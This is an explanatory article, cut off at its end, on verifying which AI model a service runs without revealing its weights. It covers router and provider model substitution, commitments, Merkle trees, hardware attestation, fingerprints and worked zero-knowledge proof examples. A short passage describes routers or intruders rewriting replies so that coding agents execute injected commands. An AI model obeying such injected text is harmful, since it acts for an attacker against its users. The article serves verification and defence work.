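# Verifying an AI model's identity without seeing its weights: zero-knowledge proofs, hardware attestation and signing keys

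## The claim to be checked and the tools for checking it

Model identity verification means establishing which AI model a service is running. Most people use large language models by sending prompts to a company's server, and they have only the company's word for which model produced the reply. Handing over the model would settle the question, but the developer has spent a great deal on training it and has commercial reasons to keep it secret. Researchers in cryptography and hardware security have therefore looked for ways to check a model's identity without seeing its weights.

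Suppose an evaluator tests a chat model in March and publishes the results. In June she wants to know whether the public service still runs that model. If the developer has changed it since, her findings may describe a model that customers can no longer buy. In *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), its summary of a research meeting, the safety research organisation FAR.AI singled out this kind of check as tractable with current methods and commercially useful. The *provider* runs the model and must show which model it is. The *checker* verifies the claim, and may be a customer, an evaluator, an auditor or a regulator.

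A model's *weights* are the numbers that training has set. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, write the work of a single artificial neuron j as

a_j = φ(Σ_i w_ij · a_i)

A neuron multiplies each output a_i of the neurons that feed it by a weight w_ij, adds up the results and applies a fixed non-linear function φ to the sum. Large models repeat this over billions of weights. Two services can run identical software and still offer different models if their weights differ.

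*Inference* means running a trained model on an input. A language model produces its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the surrounding software picks one. Settings such as temperature control how random the choice is, so the same weights can give different replies to the same prompt.

### How the claim can be false

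Many customers buy access to models through a router, also called a relay, instead of directly from the developer. The router offers many models through one interface (API). It decrypts each request and opens a separate connection to whichever upstream service it chooses. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the router therefore has the full text of every prompt and reply, and that the customer cannot tell the upstream provider's exact reply from a substitute. The router makes more profit per request if it uses a cheaper model than the one advertised.

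There is evidence that something like this happens. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced 17 unofficial resellers whose services appear in 187 academic papers, and audited three of them. Of the 24 reseller-and-model combinations tested, 11 failed a check that compares replies with profiles of known models. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of the questions in a medical benchmark correctly through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 and flagged nine for answering knowledge questions differently from the official services. Seven of the nine were among the ten relays that charged less than the official price, though the difference between the price groups could still be chance (p = 0.07). In a retest of 35 relay-and-model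 pairs about two weeks later, seven had gained or lost a flag.

The provider itself may also change the model without announcing it. *Quantisation* stores each weight with less precision, for example in 8 bits instead of 16, which saves memory and often speeds up inference. The quantised copy has different weights, but it can be very hard to tell from the original. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their 8-bit copies. The classifiers were about 50% accurate, no better than chance, although the same kind of classifier separates the text of unrelated models with about 98% accuracy. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% and its 8-bit copy 77.84%. Quantisation can also cause larger losses, as when the smaller Llama 3 8B fell from about 20% to 15% on a mathematics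 benchmark.

*Fine-tuning*, which is further training on extra data, also changes the weights. A provider may have innocent reasons for serving a fine-tuned version, such as rerouting requests when another variant is overloaded, but the evaluator's March results may not apply to it.

A provider or router that wants to escape notice need not substitute every time. If a cheaper model answers a share q of the requests, the replies follow the mixture

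(1 − q) · P_advertised + q · P_substitute

and as q shrinks, this approaches what an honest service would produce. Cai and colleagues tried a statistical test that compares samples of completions from two sources. With an 8-bit copy answering one request in five, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, which is its rate of false alarms for an honest service. Later work has done better against substitution by a different model: *API-TAIL* (2026) reports detecting a 10% share with probability of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. But the substitution remains invisible in any single reply, and a customer who cares about one reply gets little help from a statistic over hundreds.

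The provider can also exploit the audit itself. If the evaluator repeats her published March questions in June, the provider can recognise them and send only those requests to the original model.

The last threat is an intruder with access to the inference server, who could alter the stream of tokens and still leave a reply that seems competent. Help Net Security warns of this in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, a news report on a system from the AI company Anthropic. A malicious router can do the same further along the path. The harm is greatest for coding agents, which execute commands that they find in the reply. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites an earlier study that found routers in actual use capable of manipulating such traffic. It is unclear how common this is. Wu and colleagues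 confirmed no injected content in 3,332 screened replies, but their requests were harmless and standalone, and an attacker might wait for better targets.

### Four claims that look alike

"The service still runs the model tested in March" can mean at least four things. All of them refer back to *enrolment*, the recording of a reference for a model at a known time.

1. The file claim: these files are the enrolled ones.
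2. The loading claim: this machine loaded the enrolled files.
3. The reply claim: this reply came from the enrolled weights.
4. The behaviour claim: this model behaves like the enrolled one.

An inspector could examine the provider's stored weights and correctly conclude that the file claim holds, while the provider's servers run a smaller model. The loading claim can hold for one machine while a router sends the customer's request to another. Even when the request reaches the right machine, someone may edit the answer on its way back.

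The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, in announcing an audit protocol called CommitLLM, divides the reply claim into three questions: whether the provider used the stated weights, whether it left the decoding (the picking of tokens) unaltered, and whether the text stayed the same after inference. A check may answer one of these without answering the others.

The behaviour claim can be true when the other three are false, or the reverse. A quantised copy may behave almost exactly like the enrolled model although its files are different, and the enrolled weights may behave differently under a new temperature or a new system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider places before the user's text. Smaller differences can also change the wording of the output. Cai and colleagues switched off the randomness and sent 100 prompts to commercial hosts of two open models. The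 hosts' outputs never exactly matched those of the researchers' own copies, probably because of differences in serving software and in the order in which graphics processors do arithmetic. *AgentProv* (2026) describes how such differences can make an honest provider fail a test for substitution that is based on text alone.

This is why neither of the reseller audits names the model that answered. Wu and colleagues say that changed instructions, settings or cached replies could have caused the differences they saw. Zhang and colleagues treat a match with another model's profile as evidence of substitution, but not as proof.

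The evaluator needs more than the behaviour claim because she measured behaviour on only a sample of prompts, and the public will send others. No sample taken in June can show that the service behaves as before on all of them. If she can instead establish that the same weights are running with the same software and settings, then whatever was true of the model in March is still true, including its faults and anything nobody tested. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that accuracy and safety still need separate evaluation after a successful identity check.

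### The tools

A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. NIST, the US standards institute, lists two relevant properties: nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output, or two different inputs that produce the same output. In practice, changing even one weight changes the hash.

Publishing the hash of a model's weights does not prove that those weights produced a given reply. Suppose the provider publishes the correct hash in March. The provider cannot later pass off a different file as the original. But an evaluator who queries the model in June receives only text, and she cannot tell from the text which file produced it. The provider can keep the right file in storage and answer from another. If she asks the server for its hash, it can send the March string, which is already public. To link the hash to the computation, *Zero-Knowledge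 Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a scheme in which the provider publishes the hash and then sends a fresh proof with every reply.

A *commitment* is a short value that fixes some data before anyone else sees it. It is *binding* if its maker cannot later claim that it stood for different data, and *hiding* if it reveals nothing about the data. A plain hash is binding but not fully hiding, because anyone who suspects that a service runs an unmodified public model can hash the public file and compare the two hashes. Mixing a secret random number into the commitment prevents this.

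A *digital signature* is a value that the holder of a private key computes from a message and that anyone can check with the matching public key. According to NIST's glossary entry for *one way hash algorithm*, it authenticates the signer and reveals any change made after signing. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) proposes that providers sign their replies to defend against routers that rewrite them. Such a signature shows who sent the reply but not how the sender produced it, so a dishonest provider can sign the output of any model.

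A *fresh challenge*, or *nonce*, is an unpredictable, single-use value that the checker sends and the other side must include in its answer. IETF's *Nonce Extension for CMP/EST* (2024), a draft internet standard, applies this to hardware reports by having the device pass the nonce to the component that produces the report. Because the nonce is unpredictable and never reused, an answer that contains it cannot be a recording of an earlier answer.

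A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a checker that a statement about secret data is true. Three properties define it. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can prove a true statement, *soundness* means that a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false one accepted, and *zero knowledge* means that the checker learns nothing about the data except that the statement is true. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, gives a toy example: a program adds two secret numbers, and the proof shows that it ran correctly and produced 5, without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

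For a language model, the secret numbers in the toy case are the weights. The statement must also say that the weights behind a given commitment produce the reply, because it is no use knowing only that *some* weights produce it. A proof of that statement is a *proof of inference*. Not every proof of inference is zero-knowledge. The protocol of Anchuri and colleagues is fast because the provider discloses a few randomly chosen intermediate values, which reveal information about the model.

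A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a processor mode that isolates a program from everyone else on the machine, including its operator, and can report what was loaded. Intel TDX provides this for CPUs, and NVIDIA's confidential computing provides it for GPUs.

In *attestation*, the hardware records a hash of the software or data at loading, called a *measurement*, and signs it with a key that chains back to the chip maker. The checker compares the measurement with the *reference value* she expects. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the standard description of the field and sets a modest aim, which is for one end of a connection to learn whether the other is in an intended operating state. The checker must still trust the chip maker instead of relying on the provider's honesty. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that current trusted execution environments (TEEs) give limited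 protection against a sophisticated attacker with physical access, which the provider often has in this setting.

A *fingerprint* is a set of measured features of a model's weights or outputs that distinguishes it from other models. *AgentProv*, for instance, uses how often a model chooses each of several software tools in prepared situations. Matching is approximate, so the checker must choose a threshold and accept some errors. News reports often call a weight commitment a fingerprint too, as Ticong does, but a commitment changes when even one weight changes, so it can't match a slightly altered model as a useful fingerprint can.

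| Tool | Which claim it addresses | Whom or what the checker must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hash or weight commitment | File claim, once someone recomputes the value from the files | The hash or commitment scheme; whoever recomputes the value; whoever vouches that it belongs to the tested model |
| Digital signature by the provider | None of the four alone; it shows that a reply has not changed since signing | The provider's honesty and its care of the key |
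| Fresh challenge | None alone; it shows that a signature or attestation is recent | The unpredictability of the challenge |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | Reply claim, for the tokens and the arithmetic that the proof covers | The mathematics of the proof system; the verification software; the source of the commitment |
| TEE with attestation | Loading claim, if the measurement covers the weights | The chip maker and its keys; the physical protection of the machine; the source of the reference value |
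| Signing key held inside an attested TEE | Loading claim, and the reply claim if the attested software signs only what the model produced | The same as for attestation, and the attested software |
| Fingerprint of outputs | Behaviour claim, approximately | The reference measurements; the provider's inability to recognise the test prompts |

The evaluator's options in June depend on what she or someone else recorded in March. If she kept only her benchmark scores, she can test only the claim about behaviour. To test the other three claims, she needs a value computed from the weights, which she can't compute herself because she has never had the weights.

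## Enrolling a model: what to record and who vouches for it

The provider has to compute that value for her and should publish it before she begins testing. If it waits, it can first train the model on her questions, or enrol a different model from the one she tested. To enrol a model, the provider fixes an exact version, turns it into bytes in an agreed way, computes a commitment from the bytes, and publishes the commitment with a date and a signature.

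### Fixing the version

A product name is too vague to enrol, because a provider can change a great deal about a service without changing its name. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proposes a proof system for commercial language models and lists what its commitment has to cover. With adapters added, the main entries are these:

| What to record | What the provider could do by changing only this |
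|---|---|
| Weights, as the exact stored bits | Replace or retrain the model |
| Number format, with the scales that turn stored bits into numbers | Serve a cheaper, less precise copy |
| Adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a base model) | Switch on a fine-tuned variant while the base files stay the same |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | Feed the model different tokens for the same prompt |
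| System prompt and the templates around the user's text | Give the model other standing instructions, or have it reason less |
| Decoding rule, including when to stop | Cut replies short or make them more random |

Everything except the weights and adapters is small. The provider may still want to keep some of it secret, especially the system prompt, and it can commit to those parts just as it commits to the weights. If customers choose the temperature, the provider has to enrol the rule that applies their choice instead of a single value. The first version of Song's design leaves out such user-chosen settings.

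### From files to a root

Two files can hold the same weights but have different hashes, for example because one has the layers in another order or includes a timestamp. A *canonical serialisation* is a rule that allows only one string of bytes for each model. It fixes the order of the layers and the order of the bytes within a number, and it puts a name, a number format and a length in front of every piece. Without the lengths, "12" followed by "3" and "1" followed by "23" would both give "123".

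The provider could now hash the whole string at once. That would be enough for someone who always recomputes the hash from all the files, but many proof systems work through a model one layer at a time, and they need a way to show that a single layer belongs to the enrolled model. A *Merkle tree* provides it. The provider hashes each layer, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value remains, the *root*. With a hash function H,

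leaf_i = H(0, i, layer_i)

parent = H(1, left, right)

The number i fixes the layer's position. The labels 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a layer. For four layers, the tree has two parents and a root:

A = H(1, leaf_1, leaf_2)

B = H(1, leaf_3, leaf_4)

root = H(1, A, B)

Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so this example uses the last two digits of 3x + 7y + 1 as the hash of a pair (x, y). Suppose the four layers hash to 12, 47, 83 and 60, and the provider then retrains layer 3, which changes its hash from 83 to 21.

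| Value | Before | After layer 3 changes |
|---|---|---|
| leaf_1 | 12 | 12 |
| leaf_2 | 47 | 47 |
| leaf_3 | 83 | 21 |
| leaf_4 | 60 | 60 |
| A | 66 | 66 |
| B | 70 | 84 |
| root | 89 | 87 |

The change passes up through B to the root, and the other half of the tree is unchanged. To show that the original layer 3 belongs under the root 89, the provider supplies the neighbouring values 60 and 66. The checker combines layer 3's value, 83, with 60 to get 70, then combines 66 with 70 to get 89. She needs two extra values for four layers and six for sixty-four.

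The stand-in function is not binding. If layers 1 and 2 hashed to 19 and 44 instead of 12 and 47, A would still be 66, so a provider could replace both layers and keep the same root. With a proper hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a feasible way to find such a pair.

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes a scheme of this kind. The provider serialises the weights of all layers canonically and publishes their Merkle root. Each layer has a separate proof, which includes a check that the layer's weights open to that root. Without this check, a provider could prove correct arithmetic on a layer taken from another model. The checker also compares the root with the model's announced identity, which assumes that someone has announced it reliably.

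Song's commitment has more parts. Leaving out a technical label, it is

model_id = H(salt, C_W, C_raw, C_cfg)

C_raw commits to the bits the server stores. C_W commits to the integers the proof system computes with, and to parts of the configuration that change only with the weights, such as the tokenizer. C_cfg commits to the parts that change often, such as hidden prompts and sampling settings.

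The provider then signs a record containing the commitment, the model's name, the date and the serialisation rule. The signature stops the provider from disowning the record later. The provider could still write a false date, so somebody else should receive the record and note when it arrived.

None of this is very demanding. A commitment that supports proofs takes more work than a plain hash because the provider must first encode the weights in a redundant form. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype for proofs of inference, takes about 39 minutes to make the one-time commitment to a model with 400 billion parameters (weights). Each client downloads a 6.5 MB commitment. Storage can be a larger burden. Song's design needs about 64 bytes per parameter, which would be about 26 terabytes for a model of that size.

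### When the root leaks

A plain Merkle root has the same weakness as any plain hash. Anyone who holds a candidate file, such as a stolen checkpoint or the public model the provider started from, can check whether it matches the root.

A Merkle tree makes this kind of test easier because the candidate has to match only one layer. Suppose a provider fine-tunes only the last layer of a public four-layer model and keeps the result secret. To prove later that layer 4 belongs under its root, the provider has to disclose leaf_3. Anyone can then hash layer 3 of the public model, find the match, and learn which model the secret one was built on.

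Commitments to small pieces of a model leak more. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which describes a system for proving how a model was trained, commits to single rows of quantised weights. The values in a row come from a small range, so an auditor who guessed a row's contents could check the guess by recomputing the commitment. An even smaller piece, such as a block of four 4-bit weights, has only 16⁴ = 65,536 possible contents, all of which a laptop can hash in less than a second.

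The remedy is again a secret random number, called a *salt*, and here each leaf gets its own:

leaf_i = H(0, i, salt_i, layer_i)

If the salt has 256 random bits, guessing the layer correctly is no longer enough, because the guesser must also find the salt. The provider discloses hashes from lower in the tree whenever it opens a layer, so a single salt at the root does not give enough protection. Song therefore gives every column of the encoded weights its own 256-bit salt and adds another at the top. *zkLLMPoT* uses a different construction with a stronger guarantee. Every possible row is consistent with the published commitment, so even unlimited computing power would not reveal the right one. Its binding property still depends on a computation being infeasible.

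If a provider enrols the same weights twice with fresh salts, nobody can tell from the two roots that the models are the same. The provider must also guard the salts as carefully as the weights, because if it loses them, it can't open the commitment and has to enrol the model again.

A hiding commitment can also have a limited life. In some systems every proof discloses a few values from the encoded weights, and after enough proofs an observer could reconstruct the rest. Solberg (2026), whose *Sable* is a proof system for open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), reports that FlashProve's commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, that is about 16.5 million requests, consistent with the press report's figure of roughly 16 million. A service that proved a million replies a day would reach the limit in just over two weeks. The provider would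 then have to commit to the same weights again, and somebody would have to vouch for the new root. Song's design is meant to avoid the limit by never disclosing the encoded weights outside a proof.

### A commitment is not an identity

Suppose a provider advertises model A. It computes a root from the cheaper model B, publishes it under A's name, runs B honestly and attaches a proof to every reply. Each proof establishes the following:

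There are weights W and a salt s such that Commit(W, s) = C and Run(W, prompt) = reply.

This statement is true, so every proof passes, but the statement does not include the name A. The proof system's guarantee holds for whatever weights the provider chose to commit to, so a faster or more secure system would not solve the problem. The link between the commitment C and the name A has to come from outside the proof.

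Some designs restrict what a provider can commit to. Song has the provider publish a one-time setup proof, which shows that every stored weight is a legal value in the declared number format and that the integers used in later proofs follow from the stored bits by a fixed rule. The rule requires the finest scale that fits, so the provider cannot coarsen the weights during conversion. For a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, generating the setup proof took about an hour on a consumer graphics card, and checking it took a minute on an ordinary processor. These checks close loopholes, but model A and model B would both pass them, so they don't establish which one the provider committed to.

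Ticong reports from FlashProve's documentation that customers have to get the commitment from a trusted party that vouches for the model's identity, because a value that comes only from the service gives them no independent basis for comparison. Solberg applies the same rule to the commitment and to everything else that defines the computation. Sable replaces some of a model's functions with lookup tables. A server that supplied the reference value for those tables could also choose the tables, and so change the model's behaviour without changing the committed weights.

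How much the gap matters depends on the model and who is checking it. For an open-weight model there is almost no gap, since anyone can download the files, run the published conversion program and recompute an unsalted commitment. The evaluator of a closed model only wants to know whether the June service runs the model she tested in March. A commitment can settle that without the model's name, if there is proof that her March replies came from the committed weights. A customer who chose the service for the model's name needs more evidence, as does a regulator who asks whether the model came from a particular training run, because a proof of inference contains no information about the model's history.

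### Who can vouch

The evaluator is well placed to vouch for the model, and she can do so without seeing its weights. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights. The evaluator then sends her prompts, and the provider ties its replies to the commitment with proofs of inference (or with attestation, if the hardware measures the weights as it loads them). Finally, she signs a statement that contains the commitment, her results, the date and the method she used to tie the replies to the weights.

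If she signs without that tie, the statement is worth little, because the provider could have answered her from model A, enrolled model B, and then served B in June with valid proofs.

She need not check every reply. If a share q of the replies came from another model, the chance that n randomly chosen checks all miss them is

(1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 5% and n = 100, this is about 0.6%. The provider must deliver all the replies before it learns which ones she will check, or it could answer only those honestly. FlashProve reports 17 seconds and about 19 MB per proof, so a hundred checks would take roughly half an hour and a download of about 1.9 GB. Each check would have to cover the whole reply, but FlashProve's main benchmark proved only one token per request.

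The evaluator also has to test the exact version being enrolled. FlashProve proves an integer version of the model, whereas ordinary services compute in floating point, which rounds differently. Ticong reports that of 192 stored replies from floating-point inference, none matched the integer model's top-ranked token at every position. An evaluator who tested the floating-point service but signed the integer commitment would be vouching for a version she had not tested.

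If the provider commits to the weights before the test questions arrive, it can't train on the questions and still serve the enrolled weights. This matters because a model that has seen the questions in advance can get an inflated score, as Google DeepMind (2026) warns in writing about its work with outside evaluators. The commitment doesn't protect against questions that leaked before enrolment.

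An auditor who visits the provider can establish things that an outside evaluator cannot. With access to the files and the salts, the auditor can recompute the commitment directly, run the model on test prompts and look at training records. The hashing is quick. A model with 400 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 200 GB, which a machine can hash in under four minutes at one gigabyte per second. It is harder to establish that the files are model A, because the provider decides which disk to show and recomputing the commitment proves only that the files on it match the commitment. The provider will also worry that the visit exposes its weights. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), addresses a broader version of this problem. It proposes examining evidence in facilities cut off from outside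 networks. A few very simple components, which all sides have to trust, would do the hashing and comparing and control what information gets out.

A registry is an independent body that holds the record, and it doesn't need to understand the model. It mainly prevents a provider from giving the evaluator one commitment and customers another, each of which would pass its own checks. It also supplies a date that the provider did not choose. But a registry that accepts whatever providers send will record false labels too. Its listing is evidence of a model's identity only if it requires an evaluator's or auditor's signature first. MIRI's proposal could support a stricter rule, under which operators may deploy only approved models and approved *scaffolds*, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools.

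The fourth option is to record a fingerprint in the same entry as the commitment. If the entry names model A but the fingerprint resembles model B's, the mismatch reveals the false label. However, a provider could measure the fingerprint on A and compute the commitment from B, so the evaluator, the auditor or an attested machine has to measure the fingerprint on the committed weights. If the fingerprint would reveal too much about the model, the registry can store it in a form that checkers can compare without reading.

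For a closed commercial model, the most practical arrangement is probably for an evaluator to sign a commitment that a registry already holds. The signature reveals no weights and ties the record to published test results. It cannot establish where the model came from, because that requires someone to inspect the developer's internal files and training records.

### After an update

Every change to an enrolled part requires a new record, but some changes affect only a small part of the old one. If a provider rewrites its system prompt, Song's design lets it replace C_cfg under a fresh salt and keep both weight commitments, although the first version of the design still requires rerunning the setup proof. An adapter can also have its own leaf in the tree, so that the provider can add one without recomputing the base model's leaves.

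The new record should contain the hash of the previous one, so that the provider cannot drop a version from the history unnoticed. During a gradual rollout, old and new versions run at the same time, so a checker who accepts only the newest commitment would reject genuine replies from the old servers. The registry therefore needs an end date for each version as well as a start date.

The evaluator's signature on the March commitment does not cover the June one, which commits to different data. If the provider changed only one layer, it can show this publicly by reusing the old salts for the other layers, which keeps their leaves identical. With fresh salts, outsiders cannot make the comparison. Even when they can, the proportion of unchanged leaves is poor evidence that the old results still hold, because a small edit to the weights can have a large effect on behaviour.

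Re-quantisation causes the opposite problem. A weight of 0.1234, stored in 8 bits with a step of 0.01, becomes the integer 12, which stands for 0.12. If the provider converts every layer, every leaf of the tree changes, and the new root is no closer to the old one than an unrelated model's root would be. Hash functions are designed this way because, if similar data gave similar hashes, an attacker could work towards a target hash in small steps, and the commitment would no longer be binding.

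Whether a conversion is harmless can depend on how the change is measured. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely next token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3% higher. A common 8-bit floating-point format raised perplexity by only 0.7%. Integer versions of two Qwen3 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU. An evaluator interested in exam scores might accept such a conversion, but one who studies rare dangerous replies would have good reason to test the converted model again.

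Two methods could avoid a full evaluation for each format. If the conversion program is public and always gives the same output for the same input, an auditor can run it on the enrolled weights and confirm that the new root matches the result. A provider could in principle prove the conversion in zero knowledge instead, as Song's setup proof already does for one step, from the stored bits to the integers used in proofs. Either method shows that the new model was produced from the old one by a known procedure, but the evaluator must still decide whether that procedure is acceptable. How to do this reliably when the provider may be cheating is still an open question. In its call for contributions to the *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)*, FAR.AI asks how a system could tell benign optimisations from manipulation, and whether it could do so without exposing private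 data.

A provider that serves its model in several formats can enrol all of them, and the checker accepts a reply that matches any enrolled format. The provider could then serve everyone the cheapest format without failing a check, so the evaluator should test that format first.

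## How a zero-knowledge proof ties a reply to committed weights

In June the evaluator has the commitment from the March record, the prompt she just sent and the reply she received. The provider attaches a proof to the reply, and she runs a verification program that checks the proof against the commitment, prompt and reply, and either accepts or rejects it.

### The statement

The proof has to establish the following. For a public architecture A, prompt x, reply y and commitment C, the provider knows weights W and a salt s such that

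Commit(W, s) = C and A(W, x) = y

The proof must show that the provider knows suitable weights, not just that such weights exist. A commitment may be only 256 bits long, so an enormous number of weight files share any given commitment, and some of them almost certainly produce whatever reply the provider likes. Nobody can find those files, but they exist, so a proof of existence alone would be worthless. Proof systems therefore aim for *knowledge soundness*, which means that if a prover has more than a negligible chance of convincing the checker, someone who could rerun that prover with different challenges could extract valid weights from it.

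The architecture A includes the number and size of the layers, every rounding rule, the decoding rule and the stopping condition. Solberg puts the stopping condition into the statement because otherwise the provider could cut a valid reply short and the shortened reply would also be valid. If decoding is random, the statement must also fix the random seed. Otherwise the provider could try many seeds until the model gave the reply it preferred, so Solberg computes the seed by hashing the checker's nonce with the commitment, the prompt and the decoding settings.

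The weights, the salt and all intermediate values in the network stay secret. The intermediate values must be hidden because they can reveal the weights. For example, if a layer multiplies its input by a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, anyone who sees its outputs for 1,000 independent inputs can solve for the matrix. The architecture usually stays public. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), a news report in Spanish, FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture. The system prompt can also be kept secret. As Wang points out, the provider sees the user's prompt because it must run the model on it.

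The statement being proved does not specify which machine ran the model or when. Song describes the claim as possession of a valid computation, not as evidence of which GPU did the work. A provider could answer from a model that costs less to run, then run the enrolled model afterwards to make the proof. This would work only if the enrolled model gave the same reply, and the provider would save nothing because it has to run the enrolled model anyway.

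The provider also doesn't have to prove the generation token by token. Once the reply exists, the model can process the prompt and reply together in one pass, and the proof shows that the decoding rule picks the token that appears at each position in the reply. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) likewise certifies the finished sequence instead of encoding the process that generated it.

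### Turning the network into whole-number arithmetic

Proof systems work with equations in a *finite field*. The simplest kind consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, for some prime p, with arithmetic that wraps around at p. If p is 101, then 60 + 60 = 19. Fields are useful because a non-zero polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d roots. A false equation between polynomials can therefore hold at only a few points, so checking it at a random point will almost always expose a cheating provider.

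Since floating-point rounding can differ from run to run, the provider has to prove an integer version of the model. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, represent a real number as

real value = S · (q − z)

where q is a whole number, S is the step size and z is a fixed offset. With a step of 0.01 and no offset, 0.12 and 0.30 become 12 and 30. Their product, 360, counts steps of 0.0001, so the model divides by 100 and rounds to get 4, which stands for 0.04. The provider has to prove every such rounding.

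Wrapping around could let a provider cheat. With p = 101, the false claim that 60 + 60 is 19 satisfies the field equation. The provider must therefore also prove that its numbers are too small for any sum to reach p. Solberg uses a prime of about 2³¹, and a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2²⁹, which leaves little room. Other systems use primes of about 256 bits, which are large enough for any intermediate value but make each multiplication slower.

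### Checking a matrix product

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, and checking a product is much easier than computing it. For this example, let A, B and C be matrices, with their rows in brackets:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]

B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

claimed product C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The checker picks a random vector r, here (1, 10), and compares A(Br) with Cr:

Br = (5·1 + 6·10, 7·1 + 8·10) = (65, 87)

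A(Br) = (1·65 + 2·87, 3·65 + 4·87) = (239, 543)

Cr = (19·1 + 22·10, 43·1 + 50·10) = (239, 543)

The two results match. If the provider had claimed 23 instead of 22, the first entry of Cr would be 19 + 230 = 249, and the checker would reject the claim.

For n × n matrices, the check takes about 3n² multiplications, while computing the product the usual way takes n³. When n is 4,096, that is about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

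If one row of C is wrong by (d₁, d₂), the check misses the error only if d₁r₁ + d₂r₂ = 0. If d₂ is not zero, exactly one value of r₂ in the field satisfies this equation for each value of r₁, so the chance of missing the error is 1/p. For a prime near 2³¹, that is about one in two billion. Many systems reduce the chance further by drawing challenges from a larger field built on top of the small one. Solberg's larger field has about 2¹²⁴ elements for this part of the proof.

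The provider must commit to C before it learns r. If it knew that r would be (1, 10), it could claim (9, 23) as the first row, which also gives 9 + 230 = 239.

In a language model, B would be a weight matrix and A the layer's input. The checker cannot compute Br without every entry of B, so this check alone only helps someone who has the weights or suitable data from someone who does. In *Maverick* (2026), this data consists of precomputed random combinations of the weights, which the client stores and uses to check the server's matrix products. For Llama 4, whose weights take up about 400 GB, the client stores 3.3 GB. The embedding table, the part of the weights that turns tokens into vectors, accounts for 2.1 GB of that. The provider of a closed model would have to disclose this table, and a trusted party would have to compute the combinations.

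### Sumcheck, round by round

With the *sumcheck* protocol, the provider does the work on the matrices and the checker only has to verify a few small polynomials. It applies to matrix products because each entry of a product is a sum. For instance, the row (1, 2, 3, 4) times the column (5, 6, 7, 8) gives

1·5 + 2·6 + 3·7 + 4·8 = 70

Number the four positions with two bits, x₁ and x₂, so that they run 00, 01, 10, 11. The row is then 1 + 2x₁ + x₂ and the column is 5 + 2x₁ + x₂. The provider's claim is that the polynomial

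g(x₁, x₂) = (1 + 2x₁ + x₂)(5 + 2x₁ + x₂)

adds up to 70 over the four positions. The polynomial also has values at other points, such as x₁ = 3, and the protocol tests the claim there.

**Round 1.** The provider leaves the first variable open, adds up over the second, and sends

s₁(X) = g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 17 + 28X + 8X²

The checker confirms that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 17 + 53 = 70. She then picks a random number, say 3, and computes s₁(3) = 173. The provider now has to show that g(3, 0) + g(3, 1) = 173.

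**Round 2.** The provider sends

s₂(Y) = g(3, Y) = 77 + 18Y + Y²

The checker confirms that s₂(0) + s₂(1) = 77 + 96 = 173, picks another random number, say 5, and computes s₂(5) = 192.

In the final check, she verifies that g(3, 5) is 192. At that point the row formula gives 12 and the column formula gives 16, and 12 · 16 = 192.

Suppose the provider had claimed 71. It could not send the true s₁, which adds up to 70, but it might send 17 + 29X + 8X², which passes the test in round 1. At X = 3, this polynomial gives 176 instead of 173, so the provider has to send another false polynomial in round 2 and will almost certainly end up with a wrong value for g(3, 5). It avoids this only if a random challenge is a point where the false and true polynomials agree. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the chance is at most 2/p in each round. For n rounds and polynomials of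 degree d, the total chance is at most nd/p.

A sum of 2ⁿ terms takes n rounds, so the checker needs only 20 rounds for a million terms. The provider has to go through all the terms in round 1, half as many in round 2, and so on.

Running the protocol separately for every entry of a product would be wasteful. The provider instead treats the whole matrix as one polynomial, its *multilinear extension*. For the product C from the earlier example it is

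C̃(u, v) = (1−u)(1−v)·19 + (1−u)v·22 + u(1−v)·43 + uv·50

When u and v are 0 or 1, this gives the entries of C. Elsewhere it mixes all four of them. At the point (2, 3) it equals 100, or 97 if the 22 is replaced by 23. The same construction for A and B gives

C̃(2, 3) = Ã(2, 0)·B̃(0, 3) + Ã(2, 1)·B̃(1, 3) = 5·8 + 6·10 = 100

So checking one value at a random point tests the whole product. The sum on the right has one term for each column of A, or thousands in a real layer. Sumcheck reduces checking that sum to checking one value of Ã and one of B̃.

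### Finishing without the weights

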